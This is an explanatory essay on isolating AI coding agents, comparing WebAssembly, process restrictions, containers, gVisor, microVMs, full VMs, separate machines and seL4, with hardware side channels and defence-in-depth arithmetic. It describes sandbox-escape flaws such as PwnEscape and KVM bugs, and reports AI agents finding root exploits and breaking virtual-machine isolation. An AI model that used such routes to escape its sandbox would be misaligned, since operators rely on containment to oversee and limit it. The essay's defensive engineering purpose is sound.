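The kernel or hypervisor can also make the processor discard its predictions, or clear certain internal buffers, whenever it switches between parties that don't trust each other. Linux's VMScape fix clears the predictor after a guest has run and before the part of the hypervisor outside the kernel resumes, and skips this step if that part doesn't need to run. The ETH Zürich researchers had proposed clearing the predictor as a low-overhead fix, according to TechRadar's *New Spectre-based CPU vulnerability allows guests to steal sensitive data*. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) says that clearing the predictor works on all affected Intel chips, but recommends alternatives with less overhead for some families.

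Some other defences slow programs much more. *Fight Hardware with Hardware* (2024) notes that some of the processor makers' Spectre controls had been reported to slow typical work by up to 50%, which made software developers reluctant to use them. *Comprehensive Kernel Safety in the Spectre Era* (2024) measured a more thorough defence that hardens the whole kernel. The overhead was usually below 1% and never above 5% on a standard set of calculation-heavy programs and some disk and network tasks, but it was 3x to 10x on tasks that made the kernel read and write memory intensively. Few operators would accept that on every machine, so most kernels have fixes for particular known leaks instead.

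#### Simultaneous multithreading and shared cores

With simultaneous multithreading, one processor core runs two programs at once so that one can use circuits the other leaves idle. The two share the core's nearest caches and some of its buffers and predictors. Clearing these whenever the core switches programs doesn't fully separate two that run at once, because the core doesn't switch between them. Linux therefore warns administrators about VMScape if multithreading is on and no other control separates the two threads' predictions.

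Turning multithreading off closes this path but loses the extra work the second thread would have done. The loss depends on the workload and is largest on busy servers whose programs often wait for memory. A cloud provider can lose less performance by letting two programs share a core only if they belong to the same customer. This may leave some threads idle, but customers with enough work to fill their own cores keep most of the benefit.

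Separate cores don't prevent every leak, because cores on the same chip usually share a larger cache, and a hypervisor often runs on the same core as the guest it serves, as in the VMScape attack. Only a separate machine removes all shared processor hardware.

### Who has to apply the fixes

A fix for a processor flaw often requires several parties to act, and a missing step can leave the protection off.

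| Party | Its part of the work |
|---|---|
| Chip maker | Issues microcode, the updatable code inside a processor, and repairs later designs |
| Server maker | Packages the chip maker's update as firmware for each model |
| Kernel developers | Separate the page tables and clear predictors and buffers between programs |
| Hypervisor developers | Do the same between guests and the host, and tell guests which controls the processor has |
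| Operator of the host | Installs the updates, restarts machines, and decides who may share a core |
| Owner of the guest | Updates the guest's kernel, which protects programs inside the guest from each other |

In July 2025, AMD disclosed the first Transient Scheduler Attacks, flaws that reveal data through the timing of instructions. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) reports that AMD had considered its Zen 5 processors immune to two of these flaws. In November 2026, AMD listed them as affected by both, and by a third, new flaw. An operator who had ruled out Zen 5 servers based on the first announcement then had to treat them as affected.

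By then, microcode for the Zen 5 flaws had been available to Linux systems since 23 September, and the Xen hypervisor's developers had issued patches. Google had protected its hosts, which blocked leaks between virtual machines and from the host. Customers had to update their guest kernels to prevent leaks inside a virtual machine. They also had to stop the virtual machine and start it again after Google updated the processor information it reports, because rebooting only the guest's operating system would not turn the protection on. As of 12 November, Debian, a major Linux distribution, had fixed the new flaw only in its unstable branch.

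Google rates the problem as medium severity, and neither company reported any attacks. When a virtual machine runs a single agent, the provider's part of the fix matters most, but the guest's part also matters if the machine holds data the agent's code shouldn't read.

### Encrypting a virtual machine's memory

An ordinary hypervisor protects the host from a guest, but it doesn't protect the guest from the host, which can read all of the guest's memory. Confidential computing is for customers who don't want to trust the host. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor can't obtain, and it restricts which software may change each page. It also signs a report describing the software the virtual machine started with, so that a customer can check the report before sending the machine any secrets, a step called attestation. AMD's version of confidential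 computing is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX.

A sandbox instead aims to protect the host from the guest. If the owner suspects the agent inside a virtual machine, encryption protects the agent's memory from the owner but does nothing to stop the agent from attacking a flaw in the hypervisor. It can even hinder the owner, who can no longer inspect the guest's memory from outside.

Confidential computing is more useful for protecting other customers on a shared host. If one customer's code escapes and takes over the host, encryption may still protect the other customers' virtual machines. That depends on how well it withstands an attacker who controls the host, and results since 2025 give reasons to doubt that it does.

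#### Attacks that need physical access

Three attacks from 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, required someone to attach a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. WireTap broke SGX's protection on servers. Battering RAM could alter what the processor received from memory but worked only with the older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail worked with DDR5 and could only observe, but that was enough to expose secrets.

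Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind fall outside their products' threat models. This exclusion weakens the promise that customers needn't trust their provider, because the provider's staff can open the servers. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses this problem with a way to assure customers that a confidential virtual machine is running in a data centre.

In September 2026 researchers demonstrated DDRop, an attack on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. It requires control of the server's software, brief physical access and a board that costs less than $200 to build, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). Encryption in these systems hides data but does not prove that it is the latest version, so the processor can accept old data as current. On an up-to-date TDX system, the researchers could read and change protected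 memory.

#### Attacks through software alone

A host can sometimes attack a guest's encrypted memory without opening the server. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two attacks on SEV-SNP that became public in November. Skyfall requires control of the hypervisor and can reveal a guest's secrets, including a disk-encryption key in one test. Mior also requires control of the server's start-up firmware and of an attached device such as a graphics card. Mior lets the host read and change a guest's memory and forge its attestation report.

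AMD issued fixes dated 12 August but planned to send server makers the complete firmware for Skyfall only in November and for Mior only in December. Customers then have to wait for their server maker to release its version. ETH Zürich researchers tested Mior on one Zen 5 chip and consider the two previous generations potentially affected.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that a software-only attack on AMD's older, third-generation EPYC server chips can extract a secret that attestation depends on. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) lists critical flaws in Intel's TDX software among more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed in November.

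These results are serious for customers whose only protection from the host is encryption. They change little for customers running ordinary virtual machines, who already trust the host. They also don't give a sandboxed agent a new way to escape, because the attacker must first control the hypervisor. Encryption still makes attacks by a hostile host harder, so customers with sensitive data benefit from using it with a provider they also have reason to trust.

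### Removing what could leak

A bit flip in a page table can give a program control of the machine, but a side channel can only reveal data, so its harm depends on what data the machine holds. A leak from a separate computer with no valuable keys or private files does little harm, but an attacker who gains control of that computer can still use it to attack others on the network.

At 32 bytes per second, one of the rates in the table, copying 100 gigabytes, such as the stored weights of a large AI model, would take about 99 years. Copying a key takes one second, although finding it first takes most of the effort. The whole VMScape demonstration could have read at most about 35 kilobytes. Slow leaks therefore threaten passwords, login tokens and encryption keys far more than large collections of data. Small secrets are also the easiest to move to another machine.

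Some secrets have to stay in the host's memory. A host needs its disk-encryption key while it runs, and the kernel needs the addresses of its own data. Leaked kernel addresses can help an attacker gain control indirectly, because they defeat address randomisation. Trujillo and Yan did this in all ten attempts, in about nine minutes each. An administrator's stolen password or login token can also give an attacker control without any further flaw.

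Clearing secrets out of the hypervisor doesn't fully address VMScape either, because Linux kernel documentation warns that a program inside a guest may still be able to use the hypervisor to attack the guest's own kernel. Operators still need the processor fixes on any machine that keeps secrets near untrusted code. If a credential can't be removed, a short lifetime limits how long a thief can use it. A 15-minute token would have expired before the 18-minute VMScape demonstration ended, though a faster attack could still have used it.

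## What each kind of sandbox removes and what it still trusts

Every sandbox runs on a kernel, drivers, memory chips and a processor whose flaws it cannot fix. The sandbox's designer can only choose which of these parts untrusted software may send input to, and how much of each part that input reaches.

To compare the designs, suppose an agent's script reads a file in its project folder, then sends a network packet to a package registry (a server that distributes software), and the operator permits both. The designs differ in whose code handles these requests, and the script may be able to trigger a flaw in any code that processes them. In every design, the script must not read or change the host's other files.

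### Language sandboxes

WebAssembly is an instruction format that browsers and servers can run on many kinds of processor. A runtime translates each WebAssembly program into machine code and gives the program a block of memory. On 64-bit machines, the runtime usually reserves a range of addresses so large that the program can't form an address outside it. Most of that range isn't mapped to memory, so an access past the end of the block causes a page fault and the runtime stops the program.

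WebAssembly has no instruction for making a system call. To read its file, the script calls a function that the runtime supplies, and the runtime checks that the file is in a folder the operator has given the script access to. The runtime then makes an ordinary system call, and the host's kernel and disk driver fetch the data. The script can send its packet by a similar route, but only if the runtime supplies a network function.

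The trusted computing base contains the runtime, the functions it supplies, the host's kernel and the hardware. The runtime chooses the system calls, so the script can reach only a little of the kernel. But the script runs inside the runtime's process, and may gain all the rights of that process if the translator produces faulty machine code. Cloudflare's login token leaked because two programs shared a process in this way.

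In *Not So Fast* (2019), Jangda, Powers and colleagues compiled standard calculation-heavy programs to WebAssembly and found that they ran on average 45% slower than native code in Firefox and 55% slower in Chrome. Browser makers have changed their compilers since then. Compatibility is the larger problem for a coding agent, which needs shells, compilers and test tools that expect a complete operating system.

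### Process restrictions

The script can instead run as ordinary machine code while the kernel blocks some of its requests. On Linux, the kernel feature seccomp filters system calls, and Landlock lets a process give up access to everything outside chosen folders. A process can apply both to itself without administrator rights and can't remove them afterwards. On macOS, the kernel feature Seatbelt enforces similar rules. Prasakis lists the sandboxes built into Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build among those that share the host's kernel or depend on a language runtime.

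*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines the Linux features Landlock and seccomp in a sandbox for agents. Landlock enforces rules that the operator can fix in advance, such as which folders are readable. Seccomp blocks risky calls that Landlock doesn't cover. A supervisor, an ordinary program outside the sandbox, decides cases that depend on details, such as which server the script tries to contact.

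When the script opens its file, Landlock checks the path, and the kernel then reads the file as it would for any program. When the script sends its packet, Landlock can enforce a rule about port numbers by itself. If a rule names particular servers, the kernel pauses the request while the supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection. The script therefore can't redirect the connection by changing the address after the check.

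On Wang and Zheng's six-core AMD machine, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup time. The same short command took 44 times as long in Docker. The Redis database ran at full speed in Sandlock but at about 76% in Docker. Sending small messages through the supervisor increased their round-trip time from 20 to 55 microseconds, a delay too small to notice in an agent that waits seconds for a model's reply.

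The trusted computing base still includes the entire host kernel and the supervisor. Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws and side channels from their threat model and recommend a microVM for hostile code on servers that several customers share.

### Containers

Inside a container, the script's system calls still go to the host's kernel. To read the file, the kernel looks up the path among the container's files and then runs the same file-system and driver code as for any other process. To send the packet, the kernel builds it in the container's private network and passes it over a virtual cable to the host's network. The kernel usually rewrites the sender's address before the network driver sends the packet. A container can therefore make the host's kernel run more networking code than an ordinary process would.

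A container's security still depends on the whole kernel and the privileged software that sets up the container. In June 2026, the Linux distributor AlmaLinux (2026) announced a flaw in the kernel's handling of fragmented IPv6 traffic that let an ordinary user in a container become root on the host. Of AlmaLinux's releases, the flaw affected only version 10 and the related Kitten 10.

Many container products add a system-call filter, but an operator should check that it is on. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) tested five products that run AI-generated code, using each product's default settings. Daytona, the only one that used ordinary containers, had no filter on the process they examined.

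Containers are convenient because an image packages the tools a project needs, almost all Linux software runs unchanged, and the processor needs no special features.

### gVisor

gVisor puts a second kernel between the script and the host. Google's engineers wrote it in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. Its central program, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary process on the host and answers the script's system calls.

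When the script tries to read its file, gVisor diverts the call to the Sentry, which finds the file in its own records. If the Sentry doesn't already have the data, it makes its own system call to get it from the host. The Sentry also has its own network code, which builds the packet and passes it to the host's kernel to forward.

An attacker who exploits a flaw in the Sentry controls a process on the host, but a filter restricts which system calls that process can make. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the filter permitted 84. The host's kernel enforces the filter and is still in the trusted computing base. gVisor mainly reduces the attack surface, because the script can no longer choose which calls the host's kernel receives or their parameters.

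#### What gVisor slows down

The cost depends on how often a program needs the kernel. A long calculation hardly involves the Sentry, while a build tool that opens thousands of small files involves it constantly. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured the difference in *The True Cost of Containing*:

| Operation | Time compared with an ordinary container |
|---|---|
| Simple system call | 2.2 times as long |
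| Memory allocation | 2.5 times as long |
| Large download | 2.8 times as long |
| Opening a file | 216 times as long |

File opening was so slow because a separate helper process opened each file for the Sentry. In 2023 gVisor's developers let the Sentry open files itself by default, within folders the helper hands over, so the figure of 216 no longer describes a standard installation. This change requires the Sentry's filter to permit more file operations, so an attacker who takes over the Sentry can do slightly more.

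#### Whether programs still work

gVisor's developers had to rewrite Linux's behaviour from scratch, and programs can fail where the copy differs from the original. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, ran 74,379 coding tasks both in gVisor and in ordinary containers. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, uses such tasks to train AI agents and starts millions of gVisor sandboxes a day. At first, 85.18% of the tasks passed in gVisor and 86.78% in ordinary containers. After the engineers had fixed the problems they found, 86.91% passed in gVisor.

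The remaining average difference is too small to matter, and most of the failures weren't caused by gVisor, since about 13% of the tasks failed in ordinary containers too. But in one set of 89 terminal tasks, all of which passed in ordinary containers, two still failed in gVisor after the fixes. Some differences also don't show up as failures. Before one repair, a terminal program in each sandbox kept a processor core 96.6% busy while doing nothing useful.

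Tencent's engineers wrote the article for gVisor's website, so neither party is neutral. But their method of running every task in both gVisor and ordinary containers is sound, and it caught several faults that gVisor didn't cause. In one case, two parts of a build tool raced to write and delete the same folder. The bug also occurred in ordinary containers, but gVisor's slower system calls made it show up more often.

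### MicroVMs

A microVM gives the script a complete guest kernel. The best-known program for running microVMs is Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services developed for Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs on shared servers. Firecracker depends on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that uses the processor's virtualization features to run guests. KVM controls the guest's memory and processor time. Firecracker is an ordinary process that simulates the guest's few devices, chiefly a disk and a network card.

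The file read now passes through two kernels. The guest's kernel finds which blocks of its virtual disk hold the file, and the guest's driver leaves a request in memory that Firecracker can read. The processor then switches from the guest to the host, where KVM alerts Firecracker. Firecracker reads the blocks from a file on the host that holds the whole virtual disk. The host's kernel never receives the file name or the script's system call.

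The guest's kernel also builds the packet. Firecracker takes it from the virtual network card and passes it to a software network interface in the host's kernel. The host's kernel then routes it, applies any filters and sends it through the real network driver. The host's networking code therefore processes data that a hostile guest can choose.

A launcher called the jailer puts the Firecracker process in a restricted environment with a system-call filter, so a flaw in Firecracker alone should not expose the host's files. The trusted computing base still includes KVM, the rest of the host's kernel and the hardware.

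Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) reported in *Firecracker* that a microVM started running its application in less than 125 milliseconds and that one server could create up to 150 microVMs per second. Each microVM needed less than 5 megabytes beyond the memory it gave to the guest. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of Rust, compared with more than 1.4 million lines of code in QEMU, which many ordinary virtual machines use. Both also depend on KVM, which adds about 120,000 lines.

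Disk access was slow in Firecracker, which reached about 13,000 small reads per second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. This wouldn't noticeably slow an agent that mostly edits text, but it might slow a large build.

A microVM also needs access to the processor's virtualization features. Tan and colleagues preferred gVisor partly because it runs inside an ordinary rented virtual machine, while microVMs would have required them to rent whole physical servers. A microVM can also run inside another virtual machine, which is called nested virtualization, but only if the host supports it.

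### Full virtual machines

In a full virtual machine, the file and the packet follow the same route as in a microVM, but through a larger program. QEMU can simulate dozens of devices, including old disk controllers, graphics cards and USB ports, so it can run almost any operating system. Agache and colleagues measured its memory overhead at about 131 megabytes per guest, compared with about 3 for Firecracker in the same test.

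A full virtual machine is therefore not necessarily stronger than a microVM, even though people often rank it higher. The processor separates both kinds of guest from the host in the same way, but QEMU's extra devices give a hostile guest more code to attack. Desktop products often add shared folders and a shared clipboard, which are convenient but also accept input from the guest. An operator who removes every unneeded device from a full virtual machine gets much of a microVM's advantage.

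### A separate physical machine

When the script runs on a separate computer, its file read involves only that computer's kernel, drivers and disk. The packet leaves through a cable or radio link, and the owner's main computer has to process it only if the packet is addressed to the main computer or passes through it.

The two computers share no kernel, memory or processor, so the security of the main computer's files depends only on that computer, including any service it offers to the network. But if the agent's machine stores a password for the main computer, the script can use it to log in without exploiting a flaw.

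Users of a separate physical machine have to buy or rent it, keep it updated, and move work to and from it. Resetting it after a suspicious job takes much longer than deleting a microVM, and reinstalling the operating system doesn't undo changes to the firmware.

### The designs compared

| Design | What receives the script's requests first | What the host's other files still depend on | Main cost |
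|---|---|---|---|
| Language sandbox | Functions that the runtime supplies | Runtime, host kernel, hardware | Many tools don't run in it |
| Process restrictions | Host kernel, except for blocked calls | Host kernel, any supervisor, hardware | About 5 ms to start, and someone must write good rules |
| Container | Host kernel | Host kernel, container software, hardware | Roughly a quarter of a second to start in Docker |
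| gVisor | The Sentry | Host kernel, set-up software, hardware | Slow system calls and file access, a few incompatible programs |
| MicroVM | Guest kernel | Host kernel with KVM, set-up software, hardware | Up to 125 ms to start, slower disk access, needs virtualization features |
| Full virtual machine | Guest kernel | Host kernel with KVM, device simulator unless something confines it, hardware | Much more memory, more simulated devices |
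| Separate machine | That machine's own kernel | Main computer's own defences against the network | Extra hardware and slow resets |

Every sandbox in the table except the last still trusts the host's kernel (third column). The designs, from process restrictions to full virtual machines, differ mainly in how much of that kernel the script can influence.

### How much of the host's kernel still runs

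In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) tested how far these designs reduce use of the host's kernel. They recorded which lines of kernel code ran during the same kinds of work in Linux containers, gVisor and Firecracker. Both gVisor and Firecracker made the host run substantially more kernel code than ordinary Linux processes did. gVisor and the containers used largely the same code, though some parts ran more often in one than in the other.

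These designs move work out of the host's kernel but still depend on it. The Sentry is itself a Linux program that needs memory, files, threads and a network. Firecracker also needs KVM and a software network interface, which an ordinary program never uses.

Code that runs isn't necessarily code that an attacker can exploit. A script in a container can pass almost any parameters it likes to the host's kernel, while one in a microVM influences only the requests that Firecracker makes on its behalf. Andronchik and Lokhmakov measured something closer to this in May 2026. They ran a trivial command 100 times, then a Python program that loads two data-analysis libraries, and recorded how many different system calls reached the host:

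| Product | Design | Trivial command | Python program | System calls the filter permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 5 | 8 | Not determined, but 32 of 33 threads had a filter |
| E2B | MicroVM (Firecracker) | 13 | 13 | 55 |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM (libkrun) | 22 | 25 | No filter |
| gVisor | Separate program | 33 | 41 | 84 |
| Daytona | Container | 57 | 62 | No filter |

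The number for Firecracker did not change with the workload, which suggests that the guest's kernel handled the additional work. The two studies are consistent because a microVM uses a lot of host code but gives the script few ways to direct it. However, a count of system calls doesn't measure how well the kernel handles the contents of a packet, because the same call can send a harmless packet or a malicious one.

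Products with the same design also differ in how quickly they update. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the projects behind the sandboxes usually had a fix ready when they disclosed a flaw, but that the products built on them took from 0 to more than 471 days to adopt a new version. E2B's default self-hosted installation used a version of Firecracker that was 399 days old. The researchers could not determine which version E2B runs in its own cloud. A buyer should ask how quickly a vendor updates, since a good design doesn't help against a published flaw that the vendor hasn't fixed.

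### Does a separate guest kernel contain kernel exploits?

MicroVM vendors often argue that a kernel exploit inside a microVM gives the attacker only a disposable guest. The page-cache flaws of 2026 tested this claim. E2B announced that Copy Fail had not affected its sandboxes, partly because its guest kernel leaves out the faulty encryption module. A post called *Dirty Frag* reports running the public exploit for that flaw in a Docker container and in a microVM, and says the microVM contained it.

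Vendors have an interest in publishing such results and little reason to publish failures. The explanation is still convincing, because inside a microVM these exploits alter only the guest's page cache. Most of the root exploits that OpenAI's agents built would also normally give the script root only in the guest.

In its sandbox service, the cloud company Vercel (2026) runs each customer's code in a container inside a Firecracker microVM, and it assumes that the code has already taken over the guest's kernel. It counts only the microVM and a network filter on the host as security boundaries. From 18 August to 1 September 2026, Vercel offered researchers up to $50,000 per report, and up to $1 million in total, for breaking either boundary, but nothing for escaping from the container into the guest.

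#### PwnEscape

The challenge uncovered a flaw that the guest kernel could not contain. The host's kernel trusted information accompanying a guest's network packets without checking it properly. Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found the flaw using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the main reasoning tool. AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) places the fault in the host's ordinary networking code, not in KVM. The vulnerable code had been in Linux for about 18 years.

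The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Yibelo showed a guest in Vercel's live service could repeatedly read small pieces of the host's memory. Yibelo could also crash the host, along with every sandbox on it, and run code on the host as root, but only on test machines set up to match Vercel's. Vercel said that no report in the challenge showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets, and nobody has reported a real attack.

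The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10. pwn.ai found no mistake in Vercel's configuration and considered the service better protected than usual. Firecracker also worked as intended, since it was designed to pass the packet to the host. Updating the host's kernel fixes the flaw, and an operator can reduce exposure to similar flaws by giving a sandbox no network card when its work doesn't need one. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes a separate flaw in Vercel's other boundary, the network filter.

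#### Flaws in KVM itself

KVM enforces the separation between guests, so a flaw in it threatens that separation more directly. In July, AlmaLinux (2026) released fixes for Januscape, a KVM flaw that at worst let a guest escape to the host. The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) describes another KVM flaw, from September, that exposed the host's memory on Arm machines with nested virtualization enabled.

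A third followed in November. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers at Terra Security read about 127 gigabytes of a server's memory from a virtual machine they had rented from the cloud company DigitalOcean. On a shared server, that memory can include other customers' data. The researchers tested writing to host memory only on their own hardware, where the guest changed 32 bytes of the host kernel's memory.

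The flaw affected only AMD hosts with nested virtualization enabled, and many of the surveyed cloud providers had left that feature off. It came from an incomplete repair of another flaw in 2022. The maintainers learned of it on 21 October and merged a fix on 2 November. DigitalOcean patched its running servers without requiring customers to act.

Red Hat preliminarily scored the flaw 5.6 out of 10 and treated it only as a denial-of-service risk, while the kernel's maintainers scored it 8.8. The DigitalOcean test supports the higher score because the researchers read the host's memory. An operator who prioritizes updates by a single published score could have delayed this one.

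Both the Arm and the AMD flaws required nested virtualization, so an operator who doesn't need it should turn it off. The same setting lets customers run microVMs inside rented virtual machines. A company that does this strengthens the separation between its own agents, but relies on the cloud provider to enable a feature that has recently exposed hosts.

#### What the guest kernel does contain

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that an AI agent repeatedly broke an ordinary virtual machine's isolation, even after updates.

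The vendors' claim is right about flaws in the guest's kernel, but wrong if it means kernel flaws in general. Exploits that work through system calls attack the guest's kernel instead of the host's. But the host's kernel still has to run KVM and carry the guest's network traffic, and a flaw in KVM or the host's networking code can expose the host.

The four flaws above became public over about five months, while a single search by OpenAI found 948 ways for a local program to become root. Some of that difference reflects effort, because OpenAI's agents were looking for local root exploits, not ways out of a virtual machine. The rarer flaws can also do more harm, since one guest may expose every customer on the server. For code that might attack the kernel, a microVM is still a much better choice than a container, provided someone updates the host promptly.

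### seL4 and the limits of proof

Nearly every design depends on a kernel, so another approach is to build a trustworthy one. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that does only the work that needs full privilege, such as managing page tables and passing messages between programs. Drivers, file systems and network code run outside it as ordinary programs.

In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C do only what a precise mathematical specification allows. The specification describes the effect of every system call. A second, more detailed description adds the data structures and algorithms. The proof shows that the C code follows this detailed description and that the description follows the specification. A proof checker, a program that accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic, verified about 200,000 lines of proof.

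If the proof's assumptions hold, no input can make the C code write out of bounds or use freed memory in a way that breaks the specification, and the code can't omit a permission check that the specification requires. Earlier testing had found 16 defects in the code, and work on the proof uncovered another 144. With the proof, seL4 meets Anderson's third requirement, that people can analyse the enforcing part completely, but this took about 20 person-years for a kernel thousands of times smaller than Linux.

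Klein and colleagues stated what the proof takes for granted:

- The compiler translates the C code correctly.
- About 600 lines of hand-written assembly code are right.
- The start-up code leaves the machine in the expected state.
- The hardware behaves as the documentation describes, including its caches and stored address translations.

Later work shortened this list. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) checked the compiled machine code against the C code for one type of processor, which removed the need to trust the compiler for that processor. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues (2013) proved that a suitably configured seL4 keeps information from flowing between programs that should be separate, but their proof does not cover timing channels.

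The proof's hardware assumption excludes much of what can go wrong below a kernel. If Rowhammer flips a bit in a page table, the memory no longer behaves as the proof assumes. Spectre leaks data through timing, which the proof doesn't model. The proof also assumes that devices don't use direct memory access to overwrite the kernel, so the system needs a working IOMMU, trusted drivers or no devices with that access. The proof would still be correct under any of these attacks, but its guarantee wouldn't apply to the machine being attacked.

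Verification also covers only the kernel. In a system built on seL4, the network code that handles the script's packet would usually be an unverified program outside the kernel. A flaw like PwnEscape could give an attacker everything that program can reach, but wouldn't by itself give access to the kernel or to unrelated programs. This is an improvement over Linux, where the networking code runs with full privilege. An agent that needs Linux tools would still have to run Linux as a guest on seL4, and the software that simulates the guest's devices would have to be examined separately.

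### How many people use a sandbox

For most users of coding agents, whether they have any sandbox at all is a more immediate concern than which kind. Of the 68 users in Prasakis's informal survey, 26 were running one, 7 had stopped and 35 had never tried one. About a third of respondents worked in security, so the general public may use sandboxes even less. But some agents come with a sandbox, so a few respondents may have used one without knowing it.

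Prasakis attributes the low use partly to inconvenience. Among the 33 current and former users, 8 had trouble with network connections, 8 disliked having to set up their tools again, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files. SideKernel, Prasakis's microVM sandbox for Macs, is designed to remove these obstacles. It opens the current folder automatically, forwards network ports and keeps installed software. It also keeps the agent's login details on the host, where a small program adds them to the agent's requests, so code in the sandbox can't steal them.

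Prasakis tested SideKernel and four competing products for 23 convenience features. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and the other three had 12. Prasakis built SideKernel and chose the tests, so its score mainly shows that SideKernel does what Prasakis designed it to do.

Of the 35 people who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Better file sharing won't persuade someone who has never thought of using a sandbox, but agent makers could reach those people by turning one on by default.

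For convenience, SideKernel gives the agent full access to the folder the user starts it from, and Prasakis accepts that the agent may change or destroy anything there.

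## Combining layers so that one failure is not enough

A backup can protect files that a sandbox lets the agent access. William Baude's lecture notes survived because the failure on his computer didn't affect the copies at Dropbox. Engineers call this defence in depth, which means arranging several protections so that the failure of one doesn't expose what they protect. A second protection adds less the more often it fails together with the first.

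### The arithmetic of two layers

Let A be the event that one layer fails during an attack, and B the event that another layer fails. The probability that both fail is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

where P(B given A) is the probability that B happens when A has happened. Only if the two failures are independent does this equal P(A) × P(B).

If two layers each fail in 1% of attacks and their failures are independent, both fail in 1% of 1% of attacks, or one in 10,000.

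Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures come from a single cause that breaks both, such as a flaw in a kernel they share. That cause defeats both layers in 0.1% of attacks. Each layer also fails for its own reasons in 0.9% of attacks, and those failures are still independent. The total is

0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) ≈ 0.11%

This failure rate is about eleven times the rate for independent layers, and the shared cause accounts for nearly all of it. Adding a third layer with the same weakness barely helps, because the rate can't fall below 0.1%. Three independent layers would all fail in only one attack in a million.

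### How often independence fails

The best-known test of independence comes from N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the system uses the answer most versions give. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of one program. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared the answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

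Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of the inputs. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

The common faults involved programs from both universities, so contact between students doesn't explain them. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees.

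Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several former students objected that the programs were small, the testing inadequate and the development process too casual. They thought a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and cited a UCLA experiment that had found few identical ones. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA team had counted identical faults without testing whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults are quite different. They added that a NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, had also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

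The reply is convincing about independence, but the objection about size has some force. Knight and Leveson themselves had said that their result might not extend to other programs. Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, a later paper co-written by another of the critics.

Redundancy did help in the 1986 experiment. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs, and a vote among three failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. But based on the individual failure rates, a vote among three programs that failed independently would have failed on only about 0.0001%, so assuming independence would have greatly overstated the vote's reliability.

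An operator also can't easily measure how often the layers fail together. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability. Even a joint failure rate of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of realistic attacks to measure, so the case for independence has to come mainly from the design.

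Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with writing several versions of the same program, because AI models have made extra versions cheap. Students who had never met have made the same mistake in versions they wrote separately, so two security filters written by the same model could easily share one too.

### What sandbox layers have in common

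A system-call filter and a container both depend on the host's kernel. If the sandboxed software takes over that kernel through a call the filter permits, the container will almost certainly fail too.

If all the sandbox's traffic has to pass through a network filter on another machine, software that controls the sandbox's host can send any packets, but it can't change the filter's rules.

The two machines may still share a weakness. Both might run the same version of Linux, with a flaw in its networking code. One administrator's password might open both, or one person might have written both sets of rules with the same misunderstanding. A practical way to find shared weaknesses is to take one event at a time, such as a kernel flaw or a stolen password, and list which protections would still work afterwards.

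### Why an attacker spoils the percentages

Knight and Leveson chose their inputs at random, but an attacker looks for inputs that make a layer fail. An attacker who knows about a flaw can trigger it deliberately, even if ordinary use would trigger it only once in a century. When someone publishes a working exploit, the chance that an unpatched layer will fail jumps from small to nearly 100%.

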